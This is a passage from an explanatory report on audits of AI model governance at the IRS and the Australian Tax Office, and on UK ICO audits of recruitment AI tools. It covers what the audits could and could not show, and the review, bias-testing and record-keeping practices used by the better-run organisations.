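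Keeping records can make an organisation look worse. Auditors found 62 faulty entries at the IRS because it had an inventory they could examine, while the Small Business Administration had no published inventory for years. Ranking agencies by the number of faults found would wrongly favour the Small Business Administration.

A missing document doesn't prove that a system harmed anybody. ANAO examined how the ATO governed its models, and is still developing the ability to test such models in depth. Some of the models without assessments may have worked very well. The ICO also didn't measure outcomes for applicants. The probation case is more informative because the inspectors could tell in which direction the predictions were wrong.

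The reports are also better evidence about older kinds of AI than about newer ones. The ATO's 43 models each did a narrow task, and the ICO's audits of hiring companies excluded generative AI. An agent that acts in many systems would be at least as hard to list, assign to an owner and review, but these inspections didn't test that.

### What the better-run organisations did

One company whose tool graded parts of written job applications checked a random sample of the grades. It separately reviewed the grades that recruiters had changed and monitored how many they changed. The changed grades showed where recruiters disagreed with the tool, while the random sample could reveal mistakes they had missed. Reviewing only the changes would have revealed nothing about the tool's mistakes when recruiters accepted every grade.

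The best companies also collected evidence suited to what they were testing. Several hiring-tool makers tested for bias by guessing candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names, but one used an optional survey after the assessment. It then checked the tool again on a separate dataset of candidates who hadn't answered. Another provider kept no more than the last ten years of each applicant's job history and gave each employer a version trained only on that employer's candidates. Having separate versions made it clearer whose instructions the provider was following, though a small employer might not have enough candidates to train a reliable one.

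A company that predicted which candidates recruiters would favour kept good records by discussing its design choices on the same tickets its developers used to plan their tasks. Colleagues could comment before the company decided, and an auditor could later see the rejected options and the dates. The ICO praised this practice but didn't measure whether it led to fairer results.

A few employers in the ICO's work regularly reviewed their hiring outcomes for bias and made sure that the developers had tested the tools for fairness. They were exceptions, but they show that a buyer can do more than rely on the supplier's marketing.

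The two tax agencies began fixing problems before their audits ended. In November 2024 the ATO made its chief data officer accountable for implementing the government's AI policy, and it set December 2026 as the deadline for monitoring its models across the organisation. In February 2026 the IRS clarified when its rules apply to AI from outside suppliers. It also brought back a team of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers to review the highest-impact uses. The IRS still has to search thousands of older contract documents for unreported AI.
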